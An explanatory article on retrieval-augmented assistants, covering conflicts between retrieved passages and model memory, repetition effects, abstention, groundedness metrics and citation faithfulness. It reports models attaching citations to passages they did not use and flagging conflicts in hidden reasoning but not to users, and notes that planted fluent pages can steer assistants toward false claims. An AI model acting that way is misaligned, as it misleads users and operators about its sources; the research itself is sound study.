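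When a retrieved passage states the answer plainly, a good generator will usually restate it, and replacing the passage will usually change the answer. People sometimes reassure users that a search assistant "only summarises its sources", and this fairly describes many ordinary answers.

The system can sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. Lewis and colleagues' system gave correct answers to 11.8% of questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, though clues in the passages may have helped. In Chen, Mei and colleagues' more recent test on image questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.2 with one retrieved document per question, although the search had found a correct document for only 39.5% of questions. Even a perfect score on those questions would leave about 15 points to explain. Some documents not labelled as correct may have contained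 the answer, but Chen, Mei and colleagues attribute such results to parametric knowledge. This is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which presents file search as a way to "augment the models' inherent knowledge".

The reassurance that the assistant only summarises can also send an operator looking in the wrong place. Suppose the council's assistant quotes a £45 fee for a caravan permit, and the council has never charged one. An official who believes the reassurance will search the corpus for the page with the mistake. If the figure came from training, no such page exists and deleting documents won't help. The official should first check the passages that were in the prompt, then run the question again without them. If the £45 still appears, the model can produce it without the corpus, and adding a page that states there is no fee is more likely to correct the answer than removing one.

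## Conflicting evidence: training against passages, and passages against each other

A knowledge conflict arises when an assistant has two possible answers that can't both be true. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. For example, a handbook might give staff 30 days of leave, while the model would answer 28 without the handbook. In an inter-context conflict, two passages contradict each other, as when a council's old and new pages give different fees. Fouilhé and colleagues also mention intra-memory conflict, in which a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

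### Why early experiments disagreed

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer everywhere in that passage. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They measured this behaviour with a memorisation ratio:

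*M* = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model keeps the original answer 20 times, follows the altered passage 50 times and gives a different answer 30 times, *M* is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. A model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions kept it up to 75% of the time. *M* also rose with model size.

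Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a contrary answer. When ChatGPT read two such passages and none supporting its trained answer, it followed them in 96% of the cases where it chose between the two answers, and GPT-4 did so in 91%. Some of these changes were correct, because about half of ChatGPT's trained answers were wrong and some of the contrary passages were true.

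In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata summarises the two studies as finding that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the first and followed the passage about 96% of the time in the second. The 47% is his summary, and Longpre and colleagues' own results vary widely with training data and model size. He attributes the gap to how coherent the passages are, since swapping a name leaves clues to the original answer. For example, a passage might call London the capital of the United States and then mention the Washington Monument.

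Xie and colleagues' results support this explanation. On the same questions, their models mostly kept their trained answers when the passage had a swapped name, but mostly gave them up when the passage was fluent. Coherence may not explain the whole gap, though, because training matters too. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to a model's training data, its memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

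### The three-regime study

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees only a contradicting document. In the second, it also sees its own earlier answer in the conversation. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

He tested five models on 450 questions from the PopQA dataset, most of them about creative works. For each question, he chose a wrong answer of the right type and put it in one short sentence, such as "The director of this film is that person." The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 questions.

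| Model | Sentence shown alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

DeepSeek's 53.4% partly reflects hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in that test gave neither answer.

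Once the models had committed to an answer, most were harder to sway on well-known facts than on obscure ones. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 94.6% of questions about subjects with few Wikipedia page views, but on only 71.0% of questions about the most viewed subjects. Gemini's rate fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%.

The first column is closest to a user asking an assistant a single question. The second is more like a follow-up question where the search finds a passage that contradicts the previous answer. The prompt in that test also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may account for part of the drop. When the prompt only contained a report of GPT-5.5's earlier answer, without a real previous turn, the model still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

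These figures also overstate how often the false sentence replaced a correct answer. With no document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude only 52%. For the rest, the false sentence replaced a wrong answer or supplied one where the model had none.

The study has one author and one dataset, and its artificial sentences are much shorter than real passages. It didn't vary the coherence of those sentences, so its explanation of the older disagreement still depends on the older experiments. Jeripity Venkata also reports that some of the false answers were absurd. One made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul, which would be easy for a model to resist. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence shown alone, the effect of popularity in the second test shrank but didn't disappear.

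### Longer passages and newer models

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used passages written like news reports. Its 3,629 questions concern dated events, and each comes with a true passage, a false one and one that doesn't contain the answer. When the prompt allowed models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer for 42.7% of events from before its training cutoff and 92.0% of later ones. It had learned little or nothing about the later events, so it had no basis for rejecting the passage. Three other models adopted about 80% of the false answers even for the older events.

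Lai and Huang then told the models to check whether the passage was reliable and either answer from it or abstain. This raised GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers about the older events from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%, apparently because the prompt gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge. In a further test on 902 recent questions, giving the passage priority without a check raised the adoption of false answers, and adding the check lowered it again. When the passage was true, the original prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained more often.

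A better prompt warned that passages might be misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. For the older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost with the checking prompt, depending on the model. This better prompt can't do much for events the model never learned about.

More recent models show the same weakness in professional subjects. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered reliably. They gave the models an encyclopedia-style article that argued for a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted that answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their trained answers more often than the other three.

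Conflict matters less when the task is only to restate the source. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open-weight models to turn small sets of facts into sentences. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the data was only 0.05 points lower for false facts than for true ones. A few outputs departed from the data. For example, when the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. The overall gap was three to four times larger when measured with a less accurate AI judge, so other studies that rely on AI judges may also exaggerate the effect of conflict.

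Most of these tests introduce a contradiction on purpose. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that such conflicts are rare in text from real searches. The high rates above therefore describe how a model behaves when given a false passage, which may happen in only a small share of its answers.

### Majority, order, style and authority

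When passages in the prompt conflict, the number on each side affects the answer. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT kept its trained answer 86% of the time when two passages supported it and one opposed it, and 30% of the time when one supported it and two opposed it. GPT-4 kept its trained answer 50% of the time in the second case, which suggests that it gave extra weight to the passage that matched that answer.

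The order of the passages strongly affected some of these 2023 models. When one passage supported the answer it learned in training and another contradicted it, Llama 2 7B gave that answer 33% of the time if the supporting passage came first and 83% if it came last. The same change in order shifted GPT-4's rate by less than two percentage points.

A passage's style also affects how much models use it. According to Augenstein, models used passages from fact-checking sites more, probably because these state their points directly. References to outside sources made little difference, although a careful human reader might value them more than a confident tone.

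*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how signs of a source's authority affect which information 13 open-weight models prefer. The study used invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not answer from training. Each prompt contained two tables that conflicted on one fact, each attributed to a source such as a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named people and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

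Repetition reversed this ranking. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points in the probability of the answer. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but only 6 points when a single table named both users. The models were responding mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of users named as its source.

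### The GroupQA study

Real search results seldom contain exact copies, but they often repeat the same argument in different words. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether such paraphrases influence models more than independent evidence does. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4o, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Software turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and took the most relevant paragraph from each page. Two language models labelled which side each paragraph supported, and a manual check of 100 labels found 99% correct. This left 15,058 paragraphs, about nine per question, split almost equally between the two sides. The models being tested saw only the text, without source names or dates.

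The models changed their initial answers on between 10% and 22% of the questions when given the full set of paragraphs. For a random sample of 200 questions, Naphade then supplied up to ten documents containing only evidence against the initial answer. These were either different paragraphs or paraphrases of a single paragraph. The last two columns include only the cases in which the answer changed.

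| Model | Changed by different paragraphs | Changed by paraphrases | Average number needed, different | Average number needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different paragraphs did, by 6 to 12 points, but it took more of them. For Llama, different paragraphs changed more answers when there were only one or two documents, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

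This doesn't establish that repetition outweighs independent evidence when the two compete, because the experiment never set paraphrases against independent paragraphs. It may also exaggerate the advantage of paraphrases, for two reasons. Each question has only four or five paragraphs per side on average, so the sets of different paragraphs may often have been smaller than the sets of paraphrases. The labelling models also rated three-quarters of the web paragraphs as weak evidence, and a language model's paraphrase may be clearer than the original. The result is still troubling, because a model that took account of where its evidence came from should gain almost nothing from a fifth version of the same paragraph.

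In another test, the prompt already contained one paragraph for each side, and adding more evidence changed the models' answers much less often. Llama now responded more to different paragraphs than to paraphrases, but paraphrases still had more effect on some of the smaller models in some cases. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the paragraph that agreed with it came first.

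Step-by-step reasoning barely changed the probabilities. Naphade asked Llama which document had most influenced its answer, then checked by removing each document in turn. Llama named the right one for only 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents.

Naphade also concludes that larger models adjust less to evidence, but this is less certain. Across ten models from two families, model size explained less than half of the variation, and the fitted trend fell by only about a third between one billion and 70 billion parameters.

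### Three copies against one better source

Suppose a resident asks how long a caravan permit lasts. The council's regulations say six months. An old newsletter says twelve, and the corpus contains three copies of it because three departments reposted it.

Suppose the answer is either six or twelve months, and both are equally likely before anyone reads the documents. The regulations are right 90% of the time on such matters, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of six months. The newsletter is right 70% of the time, which gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of twelve.

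The second and third newsletters are copies, so they repeat any mistake in the first and add no information. The correct odds for twelve months are therefore 7/3 to 9, a probability of 21%. If the three newsletters were independent reports, their odds would multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, and the odds for twelve months would be 12.7 to 9, a probability of 59%.

Counting the copies separately therefore gives the wrong answer, even for a reader who knows exactly how reliable each source is. An assistant may do worse, because if it inserts only three passages, the copies could take all three places and the regulations would never reach the generator.

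Merging the copies into one passage before building the prompt would prevent both problems. The merged passage should keep the names of all its sources, in case some of them checked the claim independently. Schuster and colleagues point out that removing duplicates is harder in real corpora than in their experiment, and that paraphrases are especially hard to catch. Telling the models to ignore repetition and consider credibility helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning one small model and prompting it about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

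### Should the model defer to the passage?

The main reason to defer to a passage is that it may contain information the model lacks. Without passages, the models in Lai and Huang's study correctly answered only 1.3% to 10% of questions about events after their training cutoffs. Even a model that has learned a newer fact may not use it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open-weight models gave an outdated answer although they could also produce the current one. Adding a date to the prompt led them to give the current answer in 61% to 81% of these cases.

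A user can also check a passage, and an operator can correct it. The operator of a fixed corpus may be the authority on its subject. If the council's current regulations set a permit's length at six months, what a model learned in training about other councils' rules is no reason to doubt them.

The argument against relying on retrieved passages is that they can be wrong, out of date or planted. Someone who wants an assistant to repeat a false claim can write a fluent page, and the experiments on repetition suggest that several versions of the page would work better than one. Assistants that search the live web are most exposed to this, but a fixed corpus that accepts forum posts or customer reviews has some of the same risk.

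How much to trust a passage also depends on how well the model knows the subject. Let *r* be the probability that a passage is right and *m* the probability that the model's memory is right. If their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right in a given conflict, the probability that it is the passage is

*r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose passages are right 95% of the time. If the model's memory is right 60% of the time, the passage is right in 93% of conflicts, and deferring to it is a good policy. If the model's memory is right 90% of the time, the passage is right in only 68% of conflicts. Deferring to the passage is still better than relying on memory, but it gives the wrong answer in nearly a third of conflicts.

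Augenstein describes experiments in which altered passages changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. A search assistant needs roughly the opposite behaviour, since a new passage is most useful when the answer may have changed.

The passage should normally decide the answer when the question is about an operator's own current rules. When a passage about general facts contradicts something the model knows well, the model has reason to look for another source, especially if the passage comes from the open web. The operator has to spell out this policy in the prompt, because the default varies between models and, as Lai and Huang found, a vague instruction to check the passage can make answers worse.

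### How a model can show the conflict

Whichever source the model follows, it can tell the user about the disagreement. Suppose an employee asks how much annual leave they get, and the handbook, dated 2022, lists 25 days. A useful answer would report the 25 days, give the handbook's date, and note that the legal minimum in Britain is 28 days including public holidays. The two figures may be compatible, because the handbook might not count public holidays. If the assistant gives only one number without mentioning the other, the employee may not know to ask whether public holidays are included.

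Luo and colleagues say such an answer should flag the disputed claim, offer a correction, separate the document's content from the model's additions, and let the reader check the claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes a correction added after a faithful summary from less open changes, such as weakening a claim with "supposedly" or inserting judgements that aren't in the source.

Models often fail to disclose conflicts unless someone asks. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, only about a third of responses flagged the contradiction. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted it more often in their reasoning, which many chat products hide, than in the explanation meant for the user. In more realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They therefore usually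 passed on the errors users are least likely to notice without comment. These tests used no system prompt, so an operator's instructions might improve disclosure.

Software can also look for conflicts before the model writes its answer. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder to score similarity of meaning and another to score factual agreement. Their system gives the model both scores and an estimate of whether it could answer without the passage. The rate at which misleading passages overrode the model's knowledge was 29.3 points lower than with ordinary prompting. The tests used models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may benefit less.

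Asking the model a separate question may be enough to detect contradictions between passages. When Naphade asked models which side each document supported, they recognised at least 89.8% of conflicts, though they labelled individual documents less accurately. An assistant could run this check before answering and, if the passages disagree, show the user both claims with their sources and dates.

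## Sufficient, grounded, accurate: three different properties of an answer

An answer can follow its passages faithfully and still be false. Context is sufficient if it contains enough information to answer the question. Sufficiency depends only on the question and the context, so software can check it before the model writes anything. An answer is grounded to the degree that the passages support its claims, and accurate to the degree that its claims are true, whether or not the passages support them.

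Suppose a council raised the price of a parking permit from £30 to £40 in April, but its assistant's index still holds the March page. That page is sufficient to answer a question about the price, and the answer "£30" is grounded in it but inaccurate. If no page gives the price and the model answers "£40" from parametric knowledge, the answer is accurate but ungrounded. It does the resident no harm, but she can't check it, and the next answer produced this way may be false.

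Errors can also arise from how an answer combines sentences. Suppose a page about residents' permits reads, "Permit holders may park in Zone B overnight," and a page for visitors reads, "Visitors can buy a one-day permit for £5." If the assistant puts these sentences together, each matches its source word for word, but a visitor may conclude that the one-day permit covers overnight parking in Zone B and get a fine. If the assistant stated that conclusion, a careful check would find no support for it, but a check of each sentence finds nothing wrong when the reader is left to infer it.

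### What models do when the passages lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so the definition can be applied in a running assistant, where nobody has supplied the correct answer.

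The context must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to show which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he takes the train from Paris to Marseille would be enough.

A highly relevant passage can still be insufficient, like the caravan passage that only repeated the resident's question.

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 115 question-context pairs, many of them deliberately difficult. The context was sufficient in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. The researchers then tested how models answered the same questions.

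| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

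When the context was insufficient, these 2024 models abstained in at least half the cases, but most of the models gave a wrong answer in more than a third. Each question accounts for almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Adding passages seems to make models more likely to answer. In a larger test by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Models should abstain less when the passages contain the answer, so these figures alone don't show that the models guessed more.

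Gemma's results are more worrying. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The second figure covers only questions whose passages didn't contain enough information to answer them. Those questions may well be harder than average, but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

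However, the effect isn't universal. On Musique, a set of questions that each require two to four facts, retrieved passages cut a small Mistral model's abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%. Its wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because the share of correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%. The harm from answering more readily therefore depends on how often the search finds the facts needed to answer the question.

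Always abstaining when the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on the larger question sets. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, such as yes or no. In other cases, the model could answer from its training alone, or a passage supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training.

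### Answering more and being wrong more

An operator can make an assistant abstain less often, but the extra answers will usually be its lowest-confidence ones. Researchers describe this trade-off with two measures: coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct.

Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering each of the easiest 60 correctly, a 70% chance for each of the next 20 and a 30% chance for each of the last 20. If it can tell these groups apart, its operator can choose between these policies:

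| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| 80 | 71 | 9 | 89% |
| 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |

The best policy depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, abstaining is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs *c* points, the assistant should answer when its probability of being right is above

*c* / (1 + *c*)

If *c* is 1, the threshold is 50% and the assistant should answer 80 questions. If *c* is 4, as it might be for tax advice, the threshold is 80% and it should answer only 60. A test that counts only correct answers effectively sets *c* to zero, so guessing is always better than not answering.

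*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. It tested models on 1,884 difficult questions, using the same search engine for each model. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.1 Opus had almost the same accuracy, 64.6% and 65.0%, but GPT-4.1 declined to answer 3.7% of the questions, while Claude declined 26.9%. By subtraction, GPT-4.1 answered about 32% of the questions wrongly and Claude about 8%.

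To set the threshold, an operator needs to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the generator's stated confidence and a label for whether the context was sufficient. The assistant abstains when the combined score is too low. Adding the label raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's selective accuracy by over 5% compared with using confidence alone, on one set of questions when it answered about 70% of them. The label made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where the model got most questions wrong.

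Teaching a model to abstain is harder. Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in a set of training examples with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the small Mistral model on them. The model then abstained on about 2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8%, and answered about 75% incorrectly. The other four-fifths of the examples seem to have taught it to always answer.

Questions can also be unanswerable for reasons other than a gap in the corpus. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, an essay from the research organisation TAIRC, summarises a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues that tested six kinds of unanswerable request. They included vague questions and questions with a false premise, such as why the council abolished a permit it still issues. No combination of components and prompts was best on every dataset at both answering valid questions and rejecting unanswerable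 ones.

Newer systems can also search again before answering or abstaining. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system in which one model compares the passages and a draft answer with the question and lists what is missing. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on reactions, so the checking model triggers another search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even though it also had to work out which of four document collections to search.

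Repeated search turns some abstentions into correct answers, which a threshold alone can't do. If the missing information isn't in the corpus, more searching doesn't help, and the assistant still has to abstain or, like GOV.UK Chat, answer the part that its sources cover.

### Measuring groundedness

The usual way to measure groundedness is to split an answer into separate claims and check each one against the passages. "The permit costs £30 and lasts a year" contains two claims. The score is then

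groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have a language model, called a judge, check whether the passages support each claim in an answer.

Some benchmarks are stricter and count an answer as grounded only if every claim that needs support has it. This rule lowers scores considerably. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with ten such claims has only about a 60% chance of passing.

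A model can also earn a high groundedness score by saying very little. Asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which the report would support. Cheng and colleagues therefore count an answer as a failure if the judges find that it doesn't properly address the request.

The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses the strict test of groundedness. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Because the prompt includes the document, the benchmark measures the generator without a retriever. Its maintainers keep part of the benchmark private and add new models to a public leaderboard. The table gives results from December 2025 and the same models' accuracy on factual questions that they had to answer from memory.

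| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the two columns show how different recall and groundedness are. OpenAI's o3 recalled almost twice as many facts as Claude 4.5 Opus, yet its answers passed the groundedness test far less often. Recalling more facts doesn't make a model better at keeping to a document, and may sometimes lead it to add information that isn't there.

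### How far judges agree with people

FACTS Grounding uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges and averages their verdicts to score each model. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Gemini agreed with people on 76% of the answers and GPT-5 on 72%. People had rated 79% of the answers as grounded, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with them more often than Gemini or GPT-5 did.

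But such a judge would never catch an error, so Cheng and colleagues chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. Their published figures imply that Gemini caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded answers and wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 grounded ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69.

If the judges wrongly rejected grounded answers at the same rate for every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74% may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. But the rate probably varies from model to model. Judges may also favour answers like their own, which is why the benchmark uses judges from two companies.

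People don't agree with each other very well either, and their judgments often differ from GPT-4o's. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from 45 systems in a competition run by TREC, a long-standing series of evaluations for search technology. Human judges and GPT-4o rated whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. Their ratings matched exactly for 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges.

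On other questions, the human judges could see GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The rating may have helped them notice things, but it may also have swayed them.

To find out who was right, another person re-rated 537 of the disputed pairs. Among the pairs that people had first rated without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. Some of the original judges had missed statements in the middle of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as counting a passage as partial support when it was only on the same topic.

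There was only one extra judge, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4o is better than people at the task. Agreement was much stronger on which systems were best overall, because many individual errors cancel out when averaged. So model judges are more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant than for deciding whether a particular sentence is safe to publish.

### Citation precision and recall

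A citation is a narrower claim about support, that a particular source supports a particular sentence. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentences, and citation recall is the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. Thakur and colleagues give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0.

Suppose the council's assistant writes three sentences:

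| Sentence | Citation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A permit costs £30 and lasts a year. | Fees page, which gives only the price | 0.5 |
| You can apply online. | Application page, which confirms this | 1 |
| Most applications succeed. | None | 0 |

The weights add up to 1.5, so precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 over the two citations and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5 over the three sentences. If the assistant dropped the citation to the fees page, precision would rise to 1 and recall would fall to 0.33. Reporting precision alone would therefore reward an assistant for citing only the sentence it can best support.

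Readers may not notice the difference. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which people reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. People who opened the citations reported less trust.

### Sources that support a claim and sources the model used

As with the Hemingway clue, a citation may fully support an answer without showing where the answer came from. A model that cites a passage naming Berlin as the capital of Germany may have taken the answer from that passage, or it may have used what it learned in training and then found a passage that matched.

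Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the claim. They call it faithful only if the source also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. They use the term "post-rationalization" for cases where the model reaches an answer without the source and attaches the citation afterwards.

Whether the model used the passage it cites matters more to an operator than to a reader who only wants to confirm a fact. A supporting passage is good evidence for the reader either way, but if the answer came from the model's training, the operator may correct the cited page without changing the answer.

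Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by taking short phrases from a model's answers, adding them to other passages and running the model again. They used Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations. When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

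Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and checked how often it would have cited each passage without the added words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

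This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The comparison without added words also showed that counting citations anywhere in the answer can mislead. Among passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% were still cited somewhere in the answer after the change, but this was not evidence of post-rationalization, because the model had cited all of them before the change. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that the added words came from, the rate was 11% to 20%, compared with almost zero without the added words.

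Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. This is unsurprising, because an agent received the full reward for a correct answer even if its citation was wrong.

These experiments are good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The model may have used the article's information about Ledger and then matched words too loosely when it added the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the added words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. They didn't check by hand how often that explanation fits.

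### Better retrieval without better answers

In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) tested whether better search improves an assistant's answers to questions about AI policy. Their corpus, AGORA, is a curated collection of 947 laws, standards and other policy documents, which experts had divided into 7,893 passages.

The researchers trained a retriever on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages from this corpus. They also trained the generator, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then asked the system 300 questions based on expert commentary and scored its answers for accuracy from 0 to 1.

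| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral without retrieval | 0.581 |
| Original retriever, original generator | 0.605 |
| Trained retriever, original generator | 0.580 |
| Original retriever, trained generator | 0.601 |
| Trained retriever, trained generator | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 without web search | 0.777 |

The study found no detectable benefit from training the retriever. Differences of two or three points on 300 questions could be due to chance, so they don't show that the training did harm either.

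One likely reason is that the generator received less of the relevant evidence after the retriever was trained. The generator was given 20 passages, and on 50 test queries, the share of relevant passages found in the retriever's first 20 results fell from 59% to between 48% and 51%, depending on the version. Training did raise the share found in the first five results, from 22% to between 27% and 30%. The fall may be exaggerated, because the researchers had looked for relevant passages only among the original retriever's first 50 results. Relevant passages that only the trained versions found weren't counted.

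Gaps in the corpus were another reason. One question was which section of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 allows the creation of AI research institutes. AGORA didn't contain that act, so the search returned acts from earlier years, and the generator sometimes presented their contents as the 2026 law. Another question was about the public sector's role in speeding up AI adoption in South Korea. The search found documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the generator described those countries' policies as South Korea's.

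Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger retrieval can make a model more confident in a wrong answer when the right document is missing. Their evidence is a handful of examples, but the mechanism is plausible, since a better retriever finds passages that look more like the missing document. A check for sufficient context would help most in these cases, because a passage about the 2025 act is close to the question in meaning but can't answer it.

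Other errors came from conditions that similarity search handles badly. A search for policies from Virginia returned a bill from West Virginia, and a question about organisations "other than" major governmental bodies returned a US presidential order.

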